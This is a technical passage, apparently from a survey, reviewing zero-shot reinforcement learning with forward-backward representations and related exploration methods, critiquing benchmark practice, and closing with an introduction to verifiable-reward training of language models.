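The comparison agent uses TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. If it also scores badly, the recorded data probably contain too little information about the task. Its score isn't an upper limit, though, because another algorithm might score higher with the same data.

### A budget for further training

In the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (URLB; Laskin et al., 2021), agents also begin without a reward, but once they receive one, they can continue training with it for a fixed number of steps before researchers score them.

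An agent can do well under this protocol even if it can't use a new reward immediately. In the row of six squares, an agent that at first walks left regardless of the reward can still pass if it finds the sword within its budget and learns from it. The result then depends on what the agent knew beforehand, how well it explores, and how readily its network learns.

An agent that can act on a reward immediately may not improve with further training. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) let several zero-shot agents collect 250,000 more transitions, and none consistently improved on its original score. In another experiment, agents trained first on a small set of random movements and then on a large exploratory dataset. After 250,000 updates on the large dataset, they did no better than agents that started from scratch, so Jeen suggests retraining instead.

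### Rewards added to exploratory data

Most zero-shot tests use data from ExORL, which Yarats and colleagues introduced in 2022. An agent such as RND first explores a simulated environment without a task and stores its transitions. Researchers then choose a task, relabel the stored transitions with its reward, and train an offline algorithm on them. This lets them compare exploration methods using the same offline algorithm, or several offline algorithms on the same dataset.

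Yarats and colleagues state their conclusion in their paper's title, *Don't change the algorithm, change the data*. TD3 has no special protection against overestimating the value of actions missing from the data, yet *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2023) reports that it has the best overall single-task results on ExORL. With enough varied data, few of the actions that matter are missing, so the protection adds little.

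When Jeen and colleagues kept only 100,000 transitions from each dataset, the order reversed, and CQL, which deliberately lowers the estimated values of actions missing from the data, did better than TD3. The advice to change the data is therefore sound for people who can collect more, but the choice of algorithm matters for those who can't.

### Eleven methods and three datasets

Touati and colleagues compared FB with successor features built in ten ways. They used 13 tasks in four environments. Reaching 20 goals in a maze counted as one task, and the other 12 were four each for the two-legged Walker and Cheetah and the four-legged Quadruped. The data came from three exploration methods: RND, APS (which encourages diverse behaviour) and Proto. The researchers ran every combination with ten random seeds.

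FB averaged 81 per cent of TD3's score over all three datasets and 85 per cent on the RND data. The runner-up, at 74 per cent, used features from the graph Laplacian. These features change as little as possible from one state to the next while remaining different from each other. They can be surprisingly economical. On a ring of $n$ squares, two of them are enough to reach any square:

$$\phi(s) = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi s}{n},\; \sin\frac{2\pi s}{n}\right).$$

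If the weights are $\phi(g)$, the reward is $\cos(2\pi(s-g)/n)$, which is highest at the goal $g$ and falls off in both directions. An agent that maximises this reward takes the shorter way round to $g$.

The other features were unreliable. One method trains features to predict which action took the robot from one state to the next. With the APS or Proto data, it had the best score on all four Cheetah tasks, but it never scored more than 8 out of 1,000 in the maze. With the RND data, features from a compressed model of single transitions scored 759 in the maze but no more than 29 on any Cheetah task. Contrastive learning, which gives similar features to states that occur close together in time, scored 736 in the maze with the RND data but only 12 with the APS data.

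The maze results show that features can describe a state well and still be unsuitable for setting goals. Training gave several methods little incentive to learn anything beyond the agent's two coordinates, which already specify its position. But a weighted sum of two coordinates is highest at an edge, so no choice of weights can make the middle of a room the goal.

The table gives average scores for FB and for successor features whose encoder has fixed random weights. The successor-feature agent still learns the feature totals and the policy in the usual way.

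| Environment | FB, RND data | FB, APS data | FB, Proto data | Untrained encoder, RND | Untrained encoder, APS | Untrained encoder, Proto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 710 | 410 | 326 | 9 | 11 | 27 |
| Walker | 654 | 600 | 666 | 258 | 229 | 189 |
| Cheetah | 513 | 583 | 504 | 230 | 413 | 290 |
| Quadruped | 606 | 690 | 222 | 685 | 695 | 223 |

No dataset was best for every robot. The Proto data gave FB its highest Walker score and by far its lowest Quadruped score. TD3 also did badly on Quadruped with those data, so the Quadruped percentages compare one poor agent with another. Touati and colleagues acknowledge that this made one of the weaker methods look artificially good.

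FB was also no better than an untrained encoder on Quadruped, whichever explorer supplied the data. In the same work, an agent trained only to reach single states, with its goal codes averaged to represent other rewards, reached 62 per cent of TD3's score on Quadruped but only 17 per cent on Walker and 2 per cent on Cheetah. High Quadruped scores in this experiment are therefore weak evidence that a method has learned good features.

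Touati and colleagues chose the training settings by hand while watching how well agents did on the Walker tasks with the RND data, then used nearly the same settings everywhere except in the maze. This was a reasonable way to avoid tuning each method separately, but it gave the Walker results an advantage because the Walker rewards had some influence on training.

### Small and narrow datasets

Jeen and colleagues tested FB on data closer to what an ordinary business might have. They drew 100,000 transitions at random from each of three ExORL datasets, collected by RND, by DIAYN (an explorer that learns distinguishable skills) and by taking random actions. The 17 test tasks covered Walker, Quadruped, the maze and Jaco, a robot arm that reaches for targets.

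Like offline Q-learning, FB tends to overestimate the values of actions missing from the training data. In the maze, FB's predicted values rose as the data became scarcer or less varied, even though the resulting policies scored badly.

To counter this, Jeen and colleagues added a penalty to FB's loss. Apart from an entropy term, the new loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FB}} + \alpha\left(\mathbb{E}\left[F(s,\tilde a,z)\cdot z\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[F(s,a,z)\cdot z\right]\right).$$

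Here $a$ is the recorded action, $\tilde a$ is an action that the network currently rates highly, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training lowers the value of $\tilde a$ and raises that of $a$ for many task vectors $z$, which makes the agent cautious about actions missing from the data under every reward. This version is called VC-FB. A variant called MC-FB applies the same penalty to the predicted visits, $F\cdot B$, instead of the values.

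"Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data" first tested redirection in a maze, after every leftward action had been deleted from the training data. The remaining data still contained enough information to reach two goals. An agent trained with forward-backward representations (FB) reached neither goal, while one trained with the value-conservative version (VC-FB) reached both.

Across all the small datasets, FB scored 99, MC-FB 136 and VC-FB 148. VC-FB scored 20 per cent more than CQL, even though CQL had the test reward throughout training. VC-FB's gain over FB was largest on the RND data, where it scored 2.5 times as much. On the data from random actions, nearly every method did badly on every robot. With the full datasets, FB scored 256 and VC-FB 267, so the penalty made little difference.

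Reporting a score as a percentage of another method's can also hide a drop in performance. With the small datasets, FB reached 80 per cent of TD3's score, close to the 85 per cent that Touati and colleagues had found with one full dataset. But FB's own score had fallen by more than half compared with full data, and the percentage stayed similar only because TD3's score fell too.

The scores are interquartile means, which average the results after dropping the highest and lowest quarters. This keeps a few odd runs from dominating, but it can hide a task on which the agent always fails, and that failure may matter most to someone who wants to redirect a robot. For example, an agent that scores 800 on three tasks and 0 on a fourth has an ordinary mean of 600 but an interquartile mean of 800.

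Jeen and colleagues also used datasets from D4RL, another benchmark, in which the recorded agent had been pursuing a single task. FB reached only 10 per cent of CQL's score, and VC-FB reached about two thirds of it. Because the test reward was for that same task, these results show how well the methods cope with narrow data, but not whether they can redirect an agent to a different task. A factory that wants its robot arm to use the box instead of the tray needs a method that can do both.

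### BREEZE and the choice of checkpoint

Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, argue that FB needs better networks as well as protection against actions missing from the records. Their method, BREEZE, bases part of its training target only on recorded actions. Its policy is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action in several steps and can represent several very different good actions in the same state. BREEZE generates a few candidate actions and takes the one with the highest $F\cdot z$.

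BREEZE was tested on four datasets (RND, APS, Proto and DIAYN) with three robots (Walker, Jaco and Quadruped). With the full datasets, BREEZE scored highest in nine of the 12 combinations, and an agent based on Hilbert representations did so in the other three. With 100,000 transitions, BREEZE beat FB, VC-FB and MC-FB in 11 of the 12. On Walker with RND data, for example, it scored 525, compared with 264 for FB and 350 for VC-FB. The exception was Quadruped with Proto data, where BREEZE scored 181 and plain FB scored 198.

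The choice of policy seems to account for much of the gain on some robots. On Quadruped with the full RND data, BREEZE scored 725. Replacing its networks with FB's simpler ones lowered the score to 685, while replacing its diffusion policy with an ordinary Gaussian policy lowered it to 530.

BREEZE's results also include a second, less favourable measurement of VC-FB. With the full datasets, VC-FB scored lower than FB in ten of the 12 combinations, though most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. This makes it doubtful that the penalty is harmless when data are plentiful.

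Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues also found that many of the visit counts FB predicted on Walker tasks were negative, which is impossible for a discounted count, and that others were far too large. FB still scored 661 on Walker with the same explorer's data. An agent only needs to rank its actions correctly to choose well, so a high score doesn't show that its predictions are accurate.

The BREEZE scores are probably somewhat inflated for every method, because the researchers tested each agent after every 10,000 updates and reported the best average. They say this follows earlier studies, including the one by Jeen and colleagues. For example, if 100 saved versions of an agent all have a true score of 500, and the measurement errors are independent with a standard deviation of 20, the best version will appear to score about 550. With a standard deviation of 60, it will appear to score about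 650.

Choosing the best version thus helps unstable methods most. BREEZE's scores were steadier than its competitors' in most of the reported training curves, so the selection probably didn't create its lead. But the selection also breaks the rules of a zero-shot test, because finding the best version requires running the agent many times under the test rewards, which an engineer with a new reward and a frozen agent can't do.

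### An untrained encoder as a control

Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, avoid this problem by scoring the model as it stands at the end of training. Their method, RLDP, learns features by predicting the encodings of future states. Its loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\left\lVert h_t - \bar\phi(s_t)\right\rVert^2\right] + \lambda\left\lVert \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(s)\phi(s)^{\top}\right] - I\right\rVert^2,$$

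where $h_t$ is the encoding predicted for step $t$ from the starting state and the actions taken, $\bar\phi$ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Without the second term, the features of different states grew more alike during training, which reduced the range of rewards they could express. The encoder never has to evaluate a policy's next action, so it avoids the problem of missing actions, although the later training of the policy does not.

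Jajoo and colleagues compared RLDP with FB, the Proto Successor Measure (PSM) and an untrained encoder on 16 tasks, using RND data and 512 features for every method. The scores below are averages of their results over the four tasks in each environment. Pointmass is a maze with goals in four places.

| Environment | Untrained encoder | FB | PSM | RLDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 198 | 764 | 712 | 624 |
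| Cheetah | 128 | 377 | 434 | 436 |
| Quadruped | 171 | 554 | 546 | 613 |
| Pointmass | 183 | 610 | 629 | 671 |

All three learned representations did much better than the untrained encoder, but the untrained encoder's score wasn't close to zero on every task. It scored 392 when the reward was for making Walker stand, which is 43 per cent of FB's 918. A new method that scored 400 on this task would have shown almost no benefit from learning features. The same score would show a much larger benefit on Walker's flipping task, where the untrained encoder scored 132 and FB scored 977.

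An easy task can still show whether training works at all, but it should count for less than a harder one in an average. It would help if researchers reported how much a method's score exceeds the untrained encoder's, as well as the raw score.

Scores for the untrained-encoder control vary widely between studies. On Quadruped with RND data, Touati and colleagues' untrained encoder averaged 685 and beat FB, while Jajoo and colleagues' averaged 171 and lost badly. The studies used different numbers of features and different training losses, but neither comparison isolates the cause. Researchers therefore need to run the control alongside their own method instead of quoting a figure from another study. The gap also means that Quadruped tasks are easy only for some combinations of features and training.

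### How new the rewards are

The test rewards differ from those the agent has practised, but sometimes only slightly. In Touati and colleagues' experiments, half of the training task vectors pointed in random directions, and the other half were for reaching randomly chosen recorded states. In the maze test, the agent had to reach particular positions. These goals were new but of a familiar kind, so the results give little evidence of how the agent would handle a reward for visiting two rooms in turn. Rewards for walking or flipping are a better test of whether it can handle a new kind of task.

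Information about the later task can also leak into training without any reward. For example, if episodes end whenever a robot falls over, the agent gets a hint that staying upright matters. Touati and colleagues mention a dispute about APS and DIAYN, whose training used such end-of-episode signals. In some environments these signals correlate directly with the later task, and results dropped sharply when other researchers removed them.

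The 10,000 labelled states are also a generous number. A formula can label them in a moment, but a person scoring one state every two seconds would need about five and a half hours. In a sample that large, even a state that makes up one record in 1,000 will appear about ten times. Touati and colleagues call the method few-shot, not zero-shot, when the reward is given as a set of samples. Repeating the same task with 10,000, 1,000 and 100 labels would show how quickly the agent's performance falls.

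Most of these benchmarks also give the agent an exact description of its state, such as the position and speed of every joint. In later tests on Walker, Jeen added noise to this description. FB misidentified the task when $B$ received the noisy version, and the agent misjudged its state when $F$ and the policy received it. A robot that relies on cameras could have both problems.

### One policy for several rewards

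Even an agent that ignores the reward could get a high average. On Walker, the rewards for standing, walking and running are all higher when the robot is upright, and the last two are also higher when it moves forwards. An agent that always ran upright could therefore do well on all three. With the RND data, FB scored 890 for standing, 760 for walking and 388 for running, and a single policy that moved upright at a moderate speed might produce similar scores.

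On Cheetah, the reward for walking rises with forward speed up to 2 metres per second, and the reward for running rises up to 10 metres per second. A robot that always moves forwards at 2.5 metres per second would score 1,000 for walking and 250 for running. FB scored 827 and 247, so it may have ignored the reward, though these scores don't show that it did.

Walking forwards and walking backwards are different. The robot can't do both at the same moment, so if moving the wrong way earns nothing, the two rewards can add up to at most 1 per step. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, any policy $\pi$ that stays the same under both rewards must satisfy

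$$J_{\text{forwards}}(\pi) + J_{\text{backwards}}(\pi) \le 1000,$$

where $J$ is the total reward. An agent can exceed 1,000 only by changing its behaviour when the reward changes. The table applies this limit to the published scores.

| Study and data | Method | Forwards | Backwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touati and colleagues, RND | FB | 827 | 793 | 1,620 |
| Touati and colleagues, RND | Untrained encoder | 289 | 469 | 758 |
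| Touati and colleagues, APS | FB | 844 | 981 | 1,825 |
| Touati and colleagues, APS | Untrained encoder | 665 | 653 | 1,318 |
| Touati and colleagues, Proto | FB | 908 | 742 | 1,650 |
| Touati and colleagues, Proto | Untrained encoder | 287 | 664 | 951 |
| Jajoo and colleagues, RND | FB | 605 | 630 | 1,235 |
| Jajoo and colleagues, RND | RLDP | 593 | 822 | 1,414 |
| Jajoo and colleagues, RND | Untrained encoder | 148 | 273 | 420 |

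FB exceeds the limit in both studies and on all three datasets, so it clearly changes direction when the reward changes. Even the untrained encoder exceeds the limit with the APS data. Its totals below 1,000 are inconclusive, because an agent that follows the reward clumsily can also score badly.

The maze provides similar evidence. If the rewarded areas around the 20 goals don't overlap, an agent that ignores the goal can't average more than 50 across all 20. FB averaged between 326 and 710, depending on the data. The maze and Cheetah tests are therefore good evidence that researchers can redirect a frozen agent. The Walker and Quadruped averages are much weaker evidence, although the two groups count equally in the 85 per cent figure.

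### Testing with opposite rewards

A stronger test would use pairs of conflicting rewards throughout and measure the change in behaviour directly. Let $r$ and $r'$ be the two rewards, $\pi_r$ and $\pi_{r'}$ the policies the frozen agent produces for them, and $J_r(\pi)$ the total that policy $\pi$ earns under $r$. The benefit of telling the agent the right reward instead of the wrong one is, on average,

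$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[J_r(\pi_r) - J_r(\pi_{r'}) + J_{r'}(\pi_{r'}) - J_{r'}(\pi_r)\right].$$

An agent that ignores the reward produces the same policy for both rewards, so its $D$ is 0 however high its scores are. In the row of squares, suppose $r$ is 1 for the key and $r'$ is 1 for the sword. An agent that always steps left from square 3 has a $D$ of 0, although its scores of 0.9 under $r$ and 0 under $r'$ look like partial success. An agent that fetches whichever object is rewarded scores 0.9 under $r$ and 0.81 under $r'$, and its $D$ is 0.855.

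Measuring $D$ takes hardly any extra work. The researchers run each policy as they do now, then score every recorded episode under both rewards. They could do this for the running tasks on Cheetah, where FB's totals are too low to draw any conclusion from the limit of 1,000.

Both rewards in a pair should be achievable with the available data, which researchers can check by training TD3 or CQL on each. They should choose the final checkpoint in advance and pick some of the rewards only after freezing the agent. They should also run the same test on an untrained encoder and use its $D$ to judge how much of the effect requires learned features.

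A test like this is also closer to Turner and Tadepalli's definition of retargetability than an average score is. The process being tested takes a reward and returns a policy without changing any weights, and swapping the rewards should switch the outcome. One pair of rewards can only show that one swap works, so the test would need many pairs, including some unlike anything in training.

The engineers could test the robot arm by giving the same frozen agent a reward of 1 for each part on the tray, and then a reward of 1 for each part in the box instead. If the arm keeps using the tray after the change, they could train another agent directly for the box on the same records. If that agent succeeds, the problem is how the frozen agent uses rewards. If it also fails, the engineers should first collect records of the arm moving to the left.

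## Collecting data and discovering rewards without a task

If a robot arm has never moved to the left of its tray, it has to go there before engineers can redirect it to a box on that side. They could guide it by hand, but only if they already know about the box. An agent that explores before it has a task needs some other incentive to go left, and the choice of incentive affects which later rewards its recorded data can be used for.

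### Disagreement, entropy and skills

One incentive to explore is disagreement between models. In Plan2Explore, the agent seeks steps where five networks' predictions of the next image have the highest variance, so it tends to miss unvisited places where the networks already agree. In the row of squares, networks trained on squares 2 to 4 might all correctly predict that a step right from square 5 leads to square 6. The agent then gets no bonus for taking that step, so its records may never include the sword's square. A planner with a formula for the reward doesn't need that record, but a person who supplies rewards by scoring recorded steps does.

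Bonuses for prediction error have a similar weakness in simple environments. Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021) found in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent* that these bonuses worked poorly in gridworlds with doors and keys, because the networks learned to predict the next state before the policy had explored much.

State-entropy methods instead maximise

$$H = -\sum_s p(s)\ln p(s),$$

where $p(s)$ is the share of time the agent spends in state $s$. Entropy is highest when the agent spends equal time everywhere, and comes to $\ln 6 = 1.79$ for six squares. This neglects states that are few but important. Suppose the arm has 10,000 distinguishable positions with an empty gripper and 100 with a part in it. At maximum entropy it holds a part only 1 per cent of the time, although nearly every job requires holding one. In a small gridworld, Parisi and colleagues found that a bonus based on visit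 counts was higher for walking into corners than for picking up the only key.

Skill discovery gives the agent a random label $k$ to follow for an episode, and maximises the mutual information between labels and states,

$$I(S;K) = H(K) - H(K \mid S).$$

This measures how much information the visited states carry about the label. DIAYN, for example, trains a network $q$ to predict the label $k$ from the state $s$ and rewards the agent with $\ln q(k|s) - \ln p(k)$, where $p(k)$ is the label's frequency.

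With two equally common labels, the mutual information cannot exceed $\ln 2 = 0.69$. The agent can nearly reach this limit by moving between squares 2 and 3 under one label and between squares 4 and 5 under the other. It would gain almost nothing by reaching the key or the sword, so it can easily miss distant states. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2025) notes that METRA, a later method, spreads its skills out by rewarding distance travelled in a learned space.

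### Exploring where values are uncertain

None of these incentives depends on what the redirectable model still needs to learn. Armengol Urpí and colleagues therefore use a forward-backward (FB) model to choose its own training data. They train several copies of $F$, whose predictions tend to differ where data are scarce. All the copies share one $B$. If each had its own $B$, swapping two entries in both $F$ and $B$ would change $F$ but not the predicted visits $F\cdot B$, so copies could appear to disagree even when they predicted the same visits.

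With $K$ copies and their average $\bar F$, the uncertainty about the value of the policy for task vector $z$ is

$$\text{Var}\left[Q^{\pi_z}(s,a)\right] = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(F_k(s,a,z)\cdot z - \bar F(s,a,z)\cdot z\right)^2.$$

Every 100 steps, the agent samples task vectors and follows the policy whose value from the current state is most uncertain. Suppose two copies both estimate the key-fetching policy's value at 0.9, but their estimates for the sword-fetching policy are 0.2 and 0.8. The variances are 0 and 0.09, so the agent tries to fetch the sword. Whether or not it succeeds, it gets data on where that policy leads.

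Armengol Urpí and colleagues tested this on 15 tasks with Walker, Cheetah, Hopper, Quadruped and a maze. The agent learned as it explored, and they regularly measured how well it performed on test rewards without further training. It needed less experience than an FB agent that explored with random task vectors, and ended with similar or better scores. The difference was small on Cheetah, where random task vectors already worked fairly well. Exploring with random actions worked badly in all five environments.

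The experiments give less support to the idea that uncertainty about values is the right kind. A variant that measured uncertainty in $F$ did about as well, although the two measures were only weakly related in the maze ($R^2 = 0.18$). How often an agent chooses a new policy seems to matter more in some environments. On Hopper and in the maze, agents that chose only once per 1,000-step episode did noticeably worse.

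### A four-legged robot without recordings

On a physical robot, the policies must also produce movements that the hardware can carry out. In *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026) trained FB in a simulation of the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. With random task vectors, the replay buffer filled with similar, mostly slow movements, and the policies dragged the robot's feet.

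They first added a penalty for sliding feet, abrupt changes of action and high joint acceleration. The policy then maximised

$$F(s,a,z)\cdot z + \lambda\, Q_{\text{reg}}(s,a),$$

where $Q_{\text{reg}}$ predicts future penalties as negative values. This reduced the dragging but made exploration worse, probably because a robot that stands still incurs almost no penalty.

Their method, FB-MEBE, keeps the penalty but makes the robot practise reaching rare states. A density model $q$ estimates how common each recorded state is. The program then draws a state $s$ from the buffer with weight

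$$\left(q(s)+\epsilon\right)^{-\beta},$$

and gives the agent the task vector $B(s)$, which tells it to reach that state. Suppose the buffer has 100 times as many records of standing as of equally varied fast running. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, standing is the goal 100 times as often with $\beta = 0$, and the two are equally common with $\beta = 1$. With $\beta = 2$, the value that Hu and colleagues used, running is the goal 100 times as often. Attempts to run fast can produce even faster movements, which become the next rare goals. One task vector in five is still random.

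Hu and colleagues compared FB-MEBE with plain FB, FB with only the penalty, and a version with $\beta = 0$. On 17 tasks that involved moving at a given velocity, FB-MEBE had the highest average score and did especially well at high speeds. On tasks that involved tilting the body, it scored about the same as the $\beta = 0$ version, which learned faster. FB-MEBE was better at large tilts but worse at small ones. Small tilts are close to the starting posture, so random exploration already covers them, and FB-MEBE seems to have done worse on them because it spent time on rare states instead.

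The policies also worked on a real Go2 without further training. The robot followed joystick commands for speed, tilt and height, and could walk forwards with its body pitched at 15 degrees. These demonstrations don't measure how much the exploration method contributed, because the researchers report no hardware scores for the alternatives.

The exploration also used some advance knowledge of the tasks. For the velocity tasks, the density model received only forward and sideways speed, and the program discarded states where the robot had tilted by more than 21.5 degrees. For the tilting tasks, the model received only the direction of gravity relative to the body. Hu and colleagues say the method could use the full state, but density estimates become less accurate with more dimensions. $B$ also receives only the body's velocity, rotation, tilt and height, so it cannot represent a reward for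 putting a foot in a particular place.

### Human movement as a guide

Recordings of people can guide a humanoid robot towards movements worth exploring. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) introduces FB-CPR, which trains FB in simulation on experience the agent collects itself and also uses motion-capture recordings without rewards or task labels. A discriminator network, which also receives the task vector, learns to distinguish recorded movements from the agent's. The policy learns to maximise $F\cdot z$ and to produce movements that the discriminator classifies as recorded.

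The resulting model, Meta Motivo, can imitate motions, reach poses and follow rewards. BFM-Zero, which Li, Luo and colleagues published in 2025, applied this approach to a physical humanoid. Hu and colleagues call it an early effort and point out that it still depends on motion capture, which is not readily available at scale for four-legged robots.

Making movement more natural can narrow the range of rewards the agent follows. Suppose a policy would earn 10 by crawling and 6 by walking in a crouch, and the discriminator's term is 5 lower for crawling because few recordings show it. If that term has weight $\lambda$, the policy crawls when $\lambda$ is below 0.8 and walks when it is above 0.8, even though crawling earns more reward. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that FB-CPR struggles with tasks far from its recordings, such as moving on the ground.

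Its scores on such tasks are low, but higher than those of methods without the recordings. The table averages results Jajoo and colleagues report for eight crawling tasks, four with a target speed of 0 and four with a target speed of 2.

| Target speed | FB-CPR | FB | Hilbert representations | RLDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 132 | 20 | 36 | 47 |
| 2 | 18 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

FB-CPR scored highest on all eight tasks, so there is no sign that imitating people made it worse at crawling than the other methods. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the recordings. Jajoo and colleagues took FB-CPR's scores from the original paper and labeled it an "oracle" because it had help that the other methods did not. A fairer test would be to train FB-CPR with several values of $\lambda$ and measure how natural the movements look and how many different rewards the agent can follow.

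Tirinzoni and colleagues say that FB-CPR moves more like a person than agents that only optimise a reward, but sometimes looks unnatural, particularly when falling or standing. *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025) is less cautious and credits Meta Motivo with "ensuring motion naturalness". The model perceives only its own body, so no task vector would make it find its way around a room or handle objects, such as putting parts in a box.

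### Finding an unknown reward

Zero-shot methods usually compute the task vector from recorded states and their rewards. If the reward comes from a person who presses a button while watching the robot, nobody can prepare those data in advance. Touati and Ollivier suggest running an exploration policy again for some time to collect them. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026) uses the pretrained policies to explore instead.

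They start from universal successor features, so $\phi(s)$ describes the current state and $\psi(s,z)$ predicts the discounted feature totals of the policy for $z$. After each step, the agent estimates the reward weights from everything it has seen:

$$\hat z_t = V_t^{-1}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\phi(s_k)r_k, \qquad V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{k=1}^{t}\phi(s_k)\phi(s_k)^\top.$$

This is linear regression with a small penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. $V_t$ records how much the agent has already seen of each combination of features. The agent then acts for one step with the task vector

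$$z_t = \arg\max_z\left[\psi(s_t,z)\cdot\hat z_t + \sqrt{\beta_t}\sqrt{\psi(s_t,z)^\top V_t^{-1}\psi(s_t,z)}\right].$$

The first term is the policy's estimated return, and the second is larger when the policy leads to unfamiliar features. This is an upper-confidence rule, which treats an uncertain option as if it were about as good as the evidence allows.

Suppose each feature marks one region, and each candidate policy makes one discounted visit to a single region. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta_t = 1$, a region's bonus after $n$ visits is $1/\sqrt{n+1}$. After 99 visits to region A with an average reward of about 0.5, A's score is 0.6. Region B, which the agent has never visited, has a score of 1, so the agent tries B. If it gets no reward there, B's score falls to 0.71 after one visit and 0.58 after two, and the agent returns to A.

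Bagot and colleagues tested the rule in a gridworld of 81 squares with nine features. The rewards were noisy, and the agent started without knowing them. It found good behaviour after about 100 to 150 steps. A designer could have labelled all 81 squares with fewer observations, but only with access to each square's reward without visiting it.

The test is a proof of concept. Every reward was a weighted sum of the features, so the agent could express every reward it faced. The researchers also set $\beta_t$ by hand, at 1 for the first 50 steps and 0 after step 150. In a separate test without rewards, the agent explored its own features about as fast as an explorer that visited every square, but it missed some squares. It had no incentive to reach a far corner if a nearer square in the same region had the same features, so it could miss a reward confined to that corner.

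When rewards are rare, it may help to keep a varied collection of policies instead of searching only for the best one. In *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) divide behaviour into a grid of 2,500 types and store the best task vector found for each. Their program randomly changes stored vectors, runs the frozen policy with each new vector, and keeps the vector if it improves on the one stored for that type of behaviour.

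In a maze and a task with a cube, searching over 50-number task vectors worked well, while searching directly over about 20,000 network weights found almost nothing. Keeping a varied collection of policies even produced a better single policy than using the same kind of optimiser to seek only the highest reward. However, each search took 200,000 episodes, which would occupy a robot arm for 23 days at ten seconds an episode.

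Bendib and colleagues also found that data from RND were better for pretraining than data from this kind of search. The search mostly refined behaviour it had already found, so it recorded fewer new transitions. Random exploration data were also better than expert data. A frozen model can produce only the behaviour it learned during pretraining, so a longer search won't help if none of that behaviour earns the reward.

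### Exploring in a changed environment

Redirection assumes that only the reward changes, but an agent may also have to explore somewhere new. Parisi and colleagues designed C-BET to learn exploration habits in several environments and reuse them in others. It gives a bonus of

$$\frac{1}{N(s') + N(c)},$$

where $N(s')$ counts visits to the next state and $N(c)$ counts how often the agent has seen that particular change in its surroundings. Suppose the agent enters a new square by a kind of movement it has made 500 times. Counting this visit and this movement, the bonus is $1/(1+501)$, or about 0.002. If it picks up a key for the first time, the bonus is 1/2. The program resets the counts at random moments so that the bonuses don't disappear during a long pretraining phase.

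After pretraining, C-BET freezes the exploration policy and adds its action scores to those of a new policy that learns from the task's reward. At first the agent mostly explores, but the new policy's scores gradually come to dominate its choices. Parisi and colleagues pretrained agents in three gridworlds and tested them in ten, seven of them new. Agents pretrained with C-BET interacted with more objects and reached goals more often than agents pretrained on visit counts or prediction errors. Those pretrained on prediction errors often did worse than agents trained from scratch.

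C-BET could not learn the largest gridworld, a chain of 12 rooms. Its exploration can also conflict with a task, because an agent that seeks out rare changes may keep opening doors when it should leave them alone, or touch something dangerous.

In *Is Exploration All You Need?*, Balloch, Bhagat and colleagues (2024) made a broader comparison of eleven exploration algorithms. They trained agents until most had mastered an environment, then changed it without warning and let them continue learning. The table summarises which traits helped.

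| Change | Adapted well | Adapted poorly |
|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | Varied behaviour (RE3), noise in the network's weights (NoisyNets) | Bonuses tied to the effects of actions (ICM, NGU) |
| Lava blocks an easy route | Varied behaviour (RE3, RND, REVD), NGU | ICM |
| Harmless lava becomes deadly | Noise (NoisyNets), varied behaviour (RE3, RISE, REVD) | None singled out |
| A walking robot's thighs double in length | Methods that don't adjust exploration over time (NoisyNets, DIAYN) | Bonuses based on recent steps or episodes (RIDE, RISE, REVD) |

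When deadly lava became harmless and opened a shortcut, some agents found the shortcut and others never did. Those that never found it were like the agent that kept fetching the key after the reward for the sword rose to 10.

RE3 was the most consistent method overall, though not always the best. ICM learned the original tasks quickly but adapted slowly. Balloch and colleagues suggest this is because it focuses on changes the agent causes and gives too little weight to changes that happen independently. In the gridworlds, algorithms that learned the first task fastest generally adapted slowest, while in the continuous control tasks, fast learners also tended to adapt fast.

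These results are only indirect evidence about redirection, because the experiments changed how the environment worked, not the reward function. When only the reward changes, the agent's old records stay correct, so if it explored widely the first time, it may not need to explore again.

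## New rewards for language models

Most of the agents described so far began by acting at random. A large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, can already write plausible answers when reinforcement learning starts. It can therefore earn many rewards that an agent acting at random would rarely earn, but the answers it tends to write also limit which rewards can redirect it.

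### A prompt, some answers and a checker

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token. Researchers often treat the whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a single action sampled from a policy $\pi(y|x)$.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a program checks each answer and returns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. For a maths problem it compares the final answer with the known one, and for a programming task it runs tests. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe a common algorithm called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer $i$ gets an advantage

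$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one answer out of 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.9, and each wrong answer gets −0.26. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are correct, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that group.

### Asking for a change or training for it

Suppose engineers have trained a model to write programs that pass tests, and now want programs that pass without using loops. They can ask for this in the prompt, which works like the goal input of a goal-conditioned network. The weights stay the same, the model needs no new experience, and the engineers can ask for something else in the next prompt. But this works only if earlier training taught the model to follow such requests.

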